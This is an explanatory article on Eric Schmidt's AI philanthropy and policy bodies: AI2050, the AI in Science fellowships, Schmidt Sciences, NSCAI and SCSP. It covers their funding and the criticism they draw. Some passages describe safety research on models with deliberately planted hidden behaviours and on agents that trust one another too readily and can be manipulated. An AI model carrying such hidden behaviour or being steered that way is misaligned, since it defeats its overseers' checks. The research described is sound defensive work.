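# AI2050 and Eric Schmidt's other AI philanthropy and policy work

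## Which AI organisations and programmes has Eric Schmidt founded, funded or led?

AI2050 is a fellowship programme that pays researchers to work on problems whose solution would help make artificial intelligence (AI) good for society by 2050. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, conceived the programme and chairs it with James Manyika, an adviser to Schmidt's philanthropy who helped conceive it. Schmidt and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, fund it. It is one of several efforts, most of them about AI, that Schmidt has founded, funded or led since 2016. Some pay scientists, while others advise the US government on how to keep the country ahead in AI or press it from outside to do so.

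Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and was its chief executive until 2011, according to his 2025 biography for Congress, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He later became executive chairman and held that title at Alphabet, Google's parent company, when he took his first Pentagon post in 2016.

| Body or programme | Dates | Legal form | Stated purpose | Schmidt's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Innovation Board | 2016 on; Schmidt left the chair in 2020 | Federal advisory committee | Bring private-sector practice into the Defense Department | Chair |
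| Schmidt Futures | 2017 on | At first an initiative of a private company; now a charitable subsidiary of the Schmidts' foundation runs it | Find and back talented people | Co-founder, donor |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) | 2018 to October 2021 | Temporary public body under an act of Congress | Advance AI for US security and defence | Chair |
| Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) | October 2021 on | Private foundation, subsidiary of the Schmidts' foundation | Strengthen long-term US competitiveness | Founder, chair |
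| Schmidt Program at Yale | December 2021 on | University programme | Interdisciplinary study of AI | Donor |
| AI2050 | February 2022 on | Grant programme | Research on the hard problems of beneficial AI | Co-chair, donor |
| AI in Science fellowship | October 2022 on | Grant programme, through universities | Train scientists and engineers to use AI | Donor |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2024 on | Nonprofit company, subsidiary of the Schmidts' foundation | Advance science and technology | Co-founder, donor |

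### Two government appointments

Ash Carter, then defence secretary, announced the Defense Innovation Board on 2 March 2016, initially calling it the Defense Innovation Advisory Board. The Pentagon's release, carried by the US Navy's magazine CHIPS as *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), described a panel of up to 12 people whom Carter and Schmidt would choose jointly. The panel would advise on areas Silicon Valley knows well, such as rapid prototyping and data analysis, but not on military operations or strategy. At its first meeting, in October 2016, the board made 11 interim recommendations, including the creation of an institute for studying AI and machine learning.

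Congress then created a body solely for AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in one section of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. According to the statute, as quoted in the commission's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), its job was to consider how the country could advance AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reported public funding of $10 million from that year's defence funds.

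Congressional committees nominated 12 of the 15 members on NSCAI's list, and the defence and commerce secretaries nominated the other three, so Schmidt did not choose his fellow commissioners. Mac Thornberry, then the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, who is listed under Schmidt Futures. Members voted on recommendations and, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*, reached consensus on the entire final text.

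The usual dates for Schmidt's chairmanship of the National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021, start slightly too early. Doubleday (2019), in *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*, reported the choice of chair on 18 January 2019, and the commission says its work began that spring. Schmidt was still chairing the Defense Innovation Board at the time, so the two posts overlapped, although the biography for Congress suggests that one followed the other. The end date is firmer, as the commission was due to dissolve on 1 October 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

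As a public body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had disclosure duties that private organisations don't have. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to make the commission follow both laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied, and in *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) it ruled that the other act did too, as Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, explained. By the time of its final report, the commission had held five public plenary sessions, totalling about 15 hours, and released more than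 2,500 pages in response to records requests. Its official records were to go to the National Archives when it closed.

### SCSP, the private successor

Schmidt launched SCSP on 5 October 2021, four days after the commission's closing date. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) says SCSP is modelled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 and Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, led. That project was also a private attempt to write a national strategy. SCSP says its work builds on the commission's but covers more technologies than AI and more concerns than national security.

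Many of the commission's people moved to SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. Robert Work, its vice chair, and Thornberry, who had nominated Schmidt to the commission, joined SCSP's board. An SCSP staff page from late 2025 listed 23 people below the chief executive, 14 of whom had worked for the commission, including its former chief of staff and former general counsel.

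SCSP is legally unrelated to the commission, though it could easily be mistaken for the commission under a new name. A 2022 copy of SCSP's launch announcement identifies the organisation as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the "Schmidt Innovation Fund". (A private foundation is a US charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company.) That name is almost certainly shorthand for the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, because *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, a page in Cause IQ's database of nonprofits, lists SCSP among that fund's own programmes.

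Schmidt also controls SCSP. When he testified to a House committee on China, Schmidt (2023) stated in *Witness Disclosure Requirement* that he chaired SCSP and was a director of both SCSP and the Fund for Strategic Innovation. He added that in the previous three years SCSP had received no federal grants or contracts related to the hearing's subject. At the launch, SCSP presented Work, Thornberry and two other former defence and security officials, Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, as a bipartisan board that would lead the project with Schmidt. SCSP's website now lists the four as a "Board of Advisors", and advisers do not ordinarily have the legal authority of directors.

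Nobody outside the Schmidts' circle appoints SCSP's leaders, and the open-meeting and open-records laws that bound the commission Congress set up in 2018 do not apply to SCSP. This difference has become harder to see since SCSP began convening its own commissions. In October 2026 it was promoting a preliminary report from a "National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing", as well as a second commission, on quantum technology. The robotics commission is an SCSP project, although its name is very close to that of the congressional commission.

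In December 2021 the Schmidts added a university programme, the Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies and National Power at Yale. Schmidt Futures said its purpose was to encourage the study of AI across disciplines. The title suggests a more specific focus on strategy, since "national power" is a term strategists use.

### From Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences

The fellowships came from a different part of the Schmidts' giving, Schmidt Futures, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2017 to find talented people early and fund their ideas. AI was only one of its interests. Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) features 15 programmes, none with AI in its name. They include Rise, which supports teenagers from around the world, a network for climate modelling, and a fund for Afghans. AI appears in them as a tool. For example, one science fellow had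 used it to screen more than 10,000 proteins for cancer targets.

Schmidt Futures was not itself a charity in its early years. InfluenceWatch, a website on political donors run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes it as an initiative of Schmidt's for-profit company Futures Action Network LLC. *Schmidt Futures*, an entry in the membership directory of the Asian philanthropy network AVPN, also gives essentially the same company as its legal entity. Schmidt Futures says in its *Frequently asked questions* that a subsidiary of the Fund for Strategic Innovation now operates it charitably, and that its past activities drew on both "charitable and non-charitable capital".

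Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 in February 2022, with Eric and Wendy Schmidt pledging $125 million over five years. That October it announced the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship, a $148 million initiative with nine universities. Both are award programmes, not separate legal entities, and the Schmidt body in charge of each decides its terms.

Since 2024 that body has been Schmidt Sciences. The couple wrote in their announcement that it "evolved from the core science work achieved at Schmidt Futures". They chose Stuart Feldman, who had been chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, to lead it. Its *FAQs* describe a nonprofit company, again a subsidiary of the Fund for Strategic Innovation, with five centres: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems.

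Both AI fellowships moved to Schmidt Sciences. MIT News, in *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, reports that Schmidt Sciences now announces the AI2050 fellows each year, with Schmidt and Manyika still as co-chairs. There is less evidence for the second programme's move, but it is clear enough, since a post by Schmidt Sciences (2025) refers to "our AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellows".

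The International Strategy Forum, a Schmidt Futures fellowship for rising figures in geopolitics and technology, went to SCSP rather than to the science side. It chose 141 fellows from 37 nations in 2021, and a member of SCSP's foreign policy staff now supports it, according to SCSP's *Who We Are*. What remains of Schmidt Futures says it works on "specific, finite problems" linked to the couple's other philanthropy.

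After these moves, the Fund for Strategic Innovation is the parent of both Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences, which runs the two fellowships. The 2022 evidence suggests it is also the parent of SCSP. *Risk Capital in Action*, a profile of the Schmidts' giving, cites the Chronicle of Philanthropy for the $358.5 million the couple put directly into the fund in 2021, which was 94% of what they gave to their foundations and other giving vehicles that year. A shared parent makes AI2050 and SCSP less independent of each other than two think tanks with different donors would be, though it does not mean that the staff of one direct the work of the other.

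### The $400 million figure

The programme text for *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship* describes the new fellowship as part of Schmidt Futures' efforts of "more than $400M and counting" to support people who develop and use AI. UC San Diego, one of the nine host universities, described these efforts as "totaling $400 million". Neither source gives a breakdown of the figure.

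The wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes the fellowship's $148 million. AI2050's $125 million is the other obvious candidate for inclusion. If both are included, they account for $273 million, leaving at least $127 million unexplained. If only AI2050 is included, at least $275 million is unexplained. Some of the remainder may be for the AI Accelerator, a Schmidt Futures programme for projects that apply AI to subjects such as brain architecture, climate and chemistry, but neither text gives its budget. Funding for fellows in the general science programmes who use AI could also count.

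It is also unclear whether the $400 million includes the policy work. When Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, it called the programme the latest of the couple's "philanthropic efforts" to support AI research, and listed SCSP first among the earlier ones, followed by the Yale programme. The total might include money for competitiveness studies if AI research is defined that broadly, but probably does not under the narrower wording about talent.

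The $400 million total probably also mixes pledges with payments. AI2050 was eight months into a five-year, $125 million pledge when the figure appeared, so most of that money cannot have reached researchers by then. Tax filings would not show how much of the total had been paid, because private foundations must publish their grants but for-profit companies need not, and Schmidt Futures was spending money from both in 2022.

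## What do the AI2050 and AI in Science fellowships pay for, and how do they differ?

AI2050 pays researchers to study AI and its effects on society, while the AI in Science fellowship pays scientists in other fields to learn to use AI in their research. AI2050 named 127 fellows in its first five rounds. About 160 postdoctoral researchers hold AI in Science fellowships in any one year.

### The hard problems list

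AI2050 is based on a thought experiment that Schmidt Sciences sets in the year 2050: "AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" Fellows work on the problems that people would have had to solve to reach that outcome.

Manyika compiled ten such "hard problems" after talking to people who build AI and people who study its social effects. The table condenses the latest version of his *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, from June 2023.

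| Group | Problem | Some of the examples given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI | Causal reasoning, generating new knowledge, new computing hardware |
| Capabilities | 2. Fix the faults that cause harm or cost AI the public's trust | Bias, factual errors, privacy, explainability |
| Capabilities | 3. Keep ever more powerful AI safe, under control and aligned with people | Wrongly specified goals, self-improving systems, catastrophic risks |
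| Impact | 4. Use AI on humanity's greatest challenges | Health, climate, mathematics, space exploration |
| Impact | 5. Handle AI's economic effects | Future of work, competition, inclusion |
| Impact | 6. Widen access to AI and a say in its development | Research resources, equitable access to benefits |
| Responsibility | 7. Research and deploy AI responsibly in different social settings | Publication, open-source release |
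| Responsibility | 8. Manage misuse, competition and coordination between countries and companies | Cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, treaties |
| Co-evolve | 9. Adapt governments and other institutions to AI | Regulation, education |
| Co-evolve | 10. Work out what it means to be human in the age of AI | Meaning, purpose, life without economic striving |

Each entry opens with the word "solved", as if written in 2050, but Manyika defines the word loosely. It covers dramatic advances, and also enough progress to stay well ahead of a problem as AI changes. This definition makes sense for problems like security, which are never fully solved, but it leaves no clear point at which anyone could say AI2050 had failed.

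AI2050 funds more than safety research, although safety is prominent on its list of problems. Problem 1 includes progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and it belongs to the same group as problem 3, on controlling such systems. An award for making models more capable therefore fits the list just as well as one for making them safer. Someone who thinks AI capabilities are already running ahead of safety might see the awards for capabilities as a drawback.

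When Schmidt Futures launched the programme in 2022, it promised to update the list often. The current version is more than three years old but has aged fairly well, since it already includes self-improving systems and risks from many AI systems interacting.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a 2024 review by Gavin Leech, Simson Garfinkel and three co-authors, discusses the ten problems at length. For each problem, it outlines the field, highlights notable recent work and suggests next steps. It covers literature only up to January 2023, before GPT-4 and the latest version of the list, so it is now mainly useful as a picture of the field when AI2050 was choosing its first fellows.

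### Who gets AI2050 money, and how much

Researchers can't apply to AI2050, because Schmidt Sciences chooses fellows from closed nominations. This spares researchers from writing proposals, most of which fail. But a researcher whom no nominator knows can't be chosen, and outsiders can't see whom the programme passed over. This is slightly at odds with problem 6, on widening access to AI. After the 2025 round, the programme had 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship*.

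Schmidt Sciences (2024) says that AI2050 picks senior fellows for their existing contributions and that early-career fellows hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts. In practice the early-career group is broader, as one of its fellows runs a research organisation. AI2050 also requires the work it supports to be "open-source and published".

| Cohort | Senior | Early-career | Announced maximum | Average maximum per fellow per year |
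| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | $4 million (early-career only) | $133,000 (early-career only) |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | $5.5 million (early-career only) | $145,000 (early-career only) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | $12 million | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | $18 million | $214,000 |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | $16 million | $190,000 |

The averages assume two-year awards up to 2024 and three-year awards since then. In the first early-career round, Schmidt Futures set a limit of $300,000 per person over two years. The figures for the latest cohort come from *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026). All the totals are maximums; for 2025, for example, Schmidt Sciences said the fellows were "eligible to receive" more than $18 million. Between 2024 and 2026, the average maximum per year fell by about a fifth, but the average maximum for a whole award rose from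 $480,000 to about $571,000 because awards became longer.

The Schmidts' $125 million pledge runs out in early 2027, and it is unclear whether they have renewed it. Kohlhaas mentions no new pledge in reporting the 2026 awards, but those awards run for three years, so Schmidt Sciences evidently expects to pay fellows until about 2029.

It may not need a new pledge to do that. The maximums in the table add up to about $55 million, excluding the senior awards made to 12 people in 2022 and 2023. Those awards would have had to average nearly $6 million each to use up the rest of the $125 million. Some of the difference probably goes to staff, annual gatherings and the extra grants that fellows can get for computing and joint projects, but a good deal could well be left over.

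### What AI2050 fellows work on

Several of the safety projects deal with behaviour that ordinary testing could miss. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a 2024 senior fellow, is looking for ways to put an upper bound on the probability that a highly capable model does something harmful but rare. If a model fails once in every ten million requests, a developer who tries 100,000 requests will probably see no failures, but a product that handles a billion requests a day would fail about 100 times in that day.

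Adam Gleave, chief executive of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and a 2025 early-career fellow, is working on behaviour that someone has hidden in a model or that arose by accident. According to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), the team will first build models with hidden behaviours and then develop tools to find and remove them. Because the researchers will know what they planted, they can measure how well the tools work. It is unclear how well the tools will work on a model in which nobody planted anything, since accidental misbehaviour may look quite different inside the model.

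Francis Bach, a researcher at the French institute Inria and a 2026 senior fellow, plans to check AI systems from outside. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes the project as an auditing layer that compares a system's behaviour with explicit safety constraints. The audit would assess whether the evidence supports an action, whether the system needs more information first, and when it should leave the decision to someone else. This could be useful for systems that plan experiments or operate other software, where mistakes do more damage than errors in text.

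Two early-career fellows in the 2026 cohort are studying trust between AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon University wants agents to be able to verify one another's commitments in a way people can follow. Sahar Abdelnabi of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen studies agents that trust each other too much, which could let an attacker who controls one agent manipulate the others.

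Other awards have little to do with safety. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), received one in 2024 to study how AI will change employment and income (problem 5). Sendhil Mullainathan, also an economist at MIT, is working on how to turn patterns AI detects into theories scientists can test (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*).

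### How AI in Science works

The case for the AI in Science fellowship is that researchers in science and engineering have adopted AI slowly and unevenly. Schmidt Sciences expects that using AI better and more widely will help these researchers ask new questions and find "quicker and deeper answers". The programme supports about 20 faculty fellows a year as well as the 160 postdocs.

Nine universities choose and train the fellows: Chicago, Cornell, Michigan and UC San Diego in the United States; Oxford and Imperial College London in Britain; Toronto in Canada; and Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore in Singapore. Each can take up to 20 new postdocs a year for up to six years, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Schmidt Futures Fellowship at UChicago*. At Chicago, people with a recent doctorate in science, mathematics or engineering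 could apply directly. Each fellow there has two mentors, one from science or engineering and one with expertise in AI.

Actual cohorts seem to be smaller than 20. Chicago expected to fund just over 50 people in five years, and Toronto's third cohort, announced in April 2026, has 11. If a typical fellowship lasts about two years, nine universities that each took nine people a year would have 162 fellows at a time, which fits the figure of 160.

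The University of Toronto's *Meet U of T's newest cohort* (2026) illustrates the range of projects. Addis Alaminie is building a system for planning water use in large river basins, including the Nile. Ju Huang is modelling porous materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Rohan Dahale is using machine learning to link computer simulations of black holes with telescope observations, in the hope of mapping magnetic fields near the event horizon, which astronomers can't observe directly. A university official says in the article that the partnership is cultivating "safe and responsible AI research", but none of the 11 projects is about AI safety. The closest is a chemistry project that uses explainable AI to study the spin of electrons.

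Toronto planned to open another call for applications in summer 2026, so the fellowship was still recruiting in its fourth year.

### What a fellow costs

If the $148 million covers six full years, the programme can spend about $24.7 million a year, or $154,000 for each of 160 postdocs. The average maximum award for AI2050's 2026 cohort is not much higher, at $190,000 a year. Both figures are rough, and the first is the programme's budget per postdoc, while the second is the most a fellow can receive, on average.

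The AI in Science average covers more than pay, because universities also have to provide training, research support and events. The cost per postdoc was probably higher in the first year or two, when the universities had fewer fellows but still had to set up their programmes. If the $148 million also pays for the 20 faculty fellows, the average falls to about $137,000.

AI2050's average combines early-career and senior fellowships, and the senior ones probably pay more. If early-career fellows still got at most $150,000 a year, the 2022 limit, the 22 in the 2026 cohort would receive at most $9.9 million over three years. That would leave at least $1 million for each of the six senior fellows, or about $339,000 a year. Schmidt Sciences may have divided the money differently. The average probably also leaves out the extra grants for computing and joint projects.

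The two fellowships also pay for different things. Most AI2050 fellows already have a university post, so an award can pay for students, computing and time on a risky project, while AI in Science often pays for the post itself. A postdoc who could not have stayed in research without the fellowship may gain more from $154,000 than a well-funded professor would from twice as much, although the professor's award may also support several younger researchers.

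### Where the two programmes meet

The two programmes overlap on problem 4, the use of AI on humanity's greatest challenges. AI in Science works almost entirely on that problem, and AI2050 pays for some of the same kind of research. For example, Akari Asai of Carnegie Mellon, a 2026 AI2050 fellow, is studying how AI agents can use scientific literature and laboratory equipment and judge claims against evidence, a project that would also fit AI in Science.

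The two programmes share people at the University of Toronto. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who works in both chemistry and computer science, co-leads the university's AI in Science fellowship and became an AI2050 senior fellow in 2025 (Hintsa, 2025). Chris Maddison became an AI2050 fellow in 2026 and co-supervises one of that year's AI in Science postdocs. His AI2050 project, like the postdoc's, applies AI to chemistry and medicine (University of Toronto, *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*).

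AI in Science might also improve AI. Rebecca Willett, who led the Chicago programme at its launch, argued that scientists can't simply use off-the-shelf AI. They need to know how uncertain an AI system's output is and have ways to combine data with known laws of physics. Progress on either would count towards problems 1 and 2. Still, most fellows are judged by what they find out about rivers, materials or stars, so any improvement to AI is a by-product.

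### Evidence of results

Published accounts of both programmes describe activities more than results. For AI in Science, the University of Toronto lists conference talks, a workshop on large AI models, and a careers day at which fellows built models of their ideal workplace. For AI2050, Schmidt Sciences points to what past fellows went on to do. Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, started the company Liquid AI, and Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

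These careers are weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because AI2050 picks people who are already doing well. A fair test would compare fellows with people who narrowly missed selection. Only Schmidt Sciences could easily run that comparison for AI2050, because the nominations are closed. The nine AI in Science universities could run it with their own lists of unsuccessful applicants.

There is also some doubt about whether AI makes scientists more productive. In *Braver, Newer Science*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Mahesh (2025) listed this as an open question, along with how AI affects the diversity of scientists' ideas and the quality of their code. Mahesh works at Schmidt Sciences, which by then had spent three years running or inheriting a $148 million program based on the expected benefits of AI in science. Philanthropy can reasonably fund work before the evidence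 is in, but the doubt makes an evaluation more valuable.

### AI at Work and the safety grants

Schmidt Sciences is funding some research on that question through AI at Work, a programme of field studies on what happens when people start using AI in their jobs. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* lists two priorities for 2026: AI's effect on scientific productivity and how workers adjust when AI displaces them.

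In its first large round, AI at Work gave more than $3 million to 19 studies, with at most $200,000 for each. Schmidt Sciences chose them from more than 300 applicants (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). Many are randomised trials, which assign an AI tool by chance so that researchers can separate its effect from differences between the people who use it. One will follow a randomised introduction of AI to more than 1.2 million businesses in Southeast Asia. Another examines how tools that automate research change the way scientists spend their time and choose projects.

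The subject is close to AI2050's problem 5, and some of the people are again the same. Autor sat on the panel that reviewed the applications, and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist from the first AI2050 cohort, is a partner in the 2026 round. Any suitable researcher can apply, including doctoral students, whereas AI2050 relies on nominations.

Schmidt Sciences also funds safety research directly. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects (an average of about $370,000 each) on testing and evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The recipients listed in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety,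 a nonprofit, provided computing, and OpenAI gave access to its models.

The programme now appears to be called Trustworthy AI, which Mahesh's slides describe in nearly the same words as the 2025 announcement. Its scope has grown. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asks for research on why safety training still leaves models with goals that fail under pressure, on measurements and interventions that work across systems, and on how people can oversee AI that is better than they are at the task. Grants are either up to $1 million or from $1 million to $5 million or more, and Schmidt Sciences says it is most interested in the larger ones. By comparison, the whole first round totalled $10 million.

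Schmidt Sciences puts some of its safety money into joint funds. It helps fund the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body whose founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also support the fund. Schmidt Sciences has also joined the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend.

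The first $10 million safety round was about 7% of what the Schmidts committed to AI in Science. Their total spending on safety is higher, because they also fund the Trustworthy AI grants, the joint funds and the AI2050 fellows who work on problems 2 and 3. Still, AI in Science, which spreads the use of AI, is the largest single programme in the group.

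## How has Schmidt tried to shape US government policy on AI, and what do critics object to?

Schmidt worked on AI policy inside government as chair of the commission that Congress created in 2018, and since October 2021 he has worked on it from outside through SCSP. In both roles he has pressed the government to spend more on AI, adopt it faster and stay ahead of China. Critics mainly object that he held large AI investments while doing so, and that the public couldn't see what they were. There is good evidence for the investments and the secrecy, but not for the suspicion that he shaped his advice to make money.

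### The commission's spending plan

In March 2021 the commission published a final report of about 750 pages. According to *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt in the magazine The Wire China (Northrop, 2022), the report names China more than 600 times, although Congress had not named China in the commission's mandate. The commissioners thought that within a decade China could overtake the United States in AI and the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage. They wanted the Pentagon to be ready to use AI across its work by 2025.

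Their plan was expensive. The table shows the main sums, taken from *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021).

| Proposal | Position in early 2021 | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-defence AI research | About $1 billion a year | $32 billion a year in 2026 |
| Defence AI research | About $1.5 billion a year | $8 billion a year by 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation | Did not exist | $20 billion a year by 2026 |
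| Chip manufacturing in the US | Congress had approved a programme but not funded it | Perhaps $35 billion in total |

The commission asked Congress to double non-defence AI spending every year for five years, from $1 billion in 2021 to $32 billion. The National AI Initiative Act, which had become law two months earlier, set out only a modest rise over the same period.

The rows of the table overlap because some of the $32 billion would have gone through the National Technology Foundation. This new agency would have funded the stage between basic research and a finished product, in AI and other important technologies. In their foreword, Schmidt and Robert Work, the vice chair, wrote that even an extra $40 billion a year probably understated the need. They expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the years ahead and didn't want worries about deficits or industrial policy to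 prevent it.

NSCAI also proposed a White House technology council led by the vice president, an academy to train technologists for government, and easier immigration for highly skilled people. It wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

### Autonomous weapons, civil liberties and allies

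Some of the commission's most controversial advice was about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, opposed a global ban. The commission argued that the US could use such weapons lawfully if they were well tested and a human commander or operator authorised their use. It thought existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to ensure this, and saw little evidence that rival countries had anything as rigorous. It also noted that nobody yet had the technical means to verify compliance with arms control for these weapons.

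Many human rights and arms control groups doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to obey the laws of war, as the Arms Control Association noted in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The commission's assurance covers weapons whose use a human has authorised, while its critics worry most about weapons that need no such approval. But the commission didn't propose banning those weapons either.

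The commission did propose some limits. It wanted the US to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Biden administration made a similar commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and in November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both steps followed the commission's advice closely, though how much it contributed to either is hard to tell. The commission also recommended research on ways to verify future arms control agreements, so it had not permanently ruled out binding limits.

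The commission wanted a coalition of countries to promote democratic uses of new technology, and an international AI research institute. It also wanted to develop weapons standards with US allies, and to warn them that signing a treaty against autonomous weapons could make it harder for their forces to work with American ones.

On civil liberties, the commission recommended appointing senior officials responsible for AI across the government, improving oversight tools, and creating a task force on privacy and civil rights. It also said people affected by the government's use of AI should be able to seek redress. But Winters (2022), counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the campaign group that sued the commission, wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that the commission "paid lip service" to privacy and accountability and made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect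 individuals.

That goes a little too far, since redress and oversight are real protections. But nearly all the protections in the plan concern the government's own use of AI. EPIC had asked for "express, binding limits" on AI, and the commission's summary of its plan contains very little that would bind a private company.

### What became law

The commission made its recommendations easier to adopt by supplying draft legislation and executive orders with them. By June 2022, 54 pieces of legislation that the commission had written were law, according to Northrop. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that the commission's report, unlike most government reports, had not been ignored.

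The count of 54 gives large and small measures equal weight. Much of the commission's success came through the annual defence act, a huge bill to which members of Congress can attach many minor provisions. In 2021, for example, Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik offered 11 amendments based on the commission's work, and a House committee adopted them by voice vote, according to a statement from Langevin on the Vote Smart website. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the defence act for 2022 also required the Pentagon to tell Congress how it would respond to the commission's recommendations. This put pressure on the Pentagon but did not oblige it to agree with them.

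The expensive proposals did less well. Congress never enacted the schedule of yearly doublings. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research for 2022, fairly close to the $2 billion that the first doubling implied, but the later doublings called for much larger increases. Congress didn't create a National Technology Foundation either. The closest equivalent is a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation, which the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 wrote into law.

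The same act was the big exception on funding, providing about $52 billion for the chip industry, more than the commission had asked for. By August 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion in awards under the act, according to Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, argues in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in shaping it.

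They probably helped, but the idea already had support in Congress and the White House. Congress had approved the chip programme in the defence act of January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, and the programme's backers were already looking for money. President Biden had also said he supported spending tens of billions on chips.

### SCSP's methods and aims

When the commission closed, Schmidt committed his own money to keeping its team together at SCSP (Miller, 2021, *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*). SCSP was modeled on the Rockefeller and Kissinger project of the 1950s, which gathered experts from business, the military and universities to write reports on the country's largest problems, with the aim of building a national consensus on how to meet the Soviet threat. Accounts differ on who thought of reviving it. Northrop credits Schmidt, who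 had just written a book on AI with Kissinger, while AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine, credits Kissinger.

This approach suits a group that wants to change US policy quickly, because members of both parties can support the result. It is less effective for testing whether the starting assumptions are right. Some experts told Northrop that there was more disagreement about China and AI than the credentials of Schmidt's circle suggested.

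SCSP wants the US to "win the techno-economic competition" by 2030. On its *What We Do* web page, it calls 2025 to 2030 "the critical window" and says rivalry with China and Russia leaves a shrinking margin for error. The mission statement gives no criteria for deciding whether a country has won, so the deadline is hard to assess.

Schmidt took a similar message to Congress in April 2025, when he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as SCSP's chair. He told members that data centres would need another 29 gigawatts of electricity by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) He said the industry needed energy of every kind, and quickly. He also warned that if China were first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, global power would shift in ways nobody could predict.

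SCSP also brings officials and companies together in person, including at its AI Expo in Washington in June 2025. A reporter for Fortune (2025) described the event as built around Schmidt's view that AI, business, geopolitics and defence are all connected. SCSP also runs commissions on fusion energy, robotics and quantum technology.

### The 2026 report on work

SCSP's newest large project is about jobs. On 2 December 2026, a task force it runs with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*. The task force found that AI had not caused mass unemployment, and that entry-level hiring had stalled in some fields for unclear reasons. It also thought AI might change the tasks within a job long before it changed the number of jobs, so employment totals could look healthy while the work changed a great deal.

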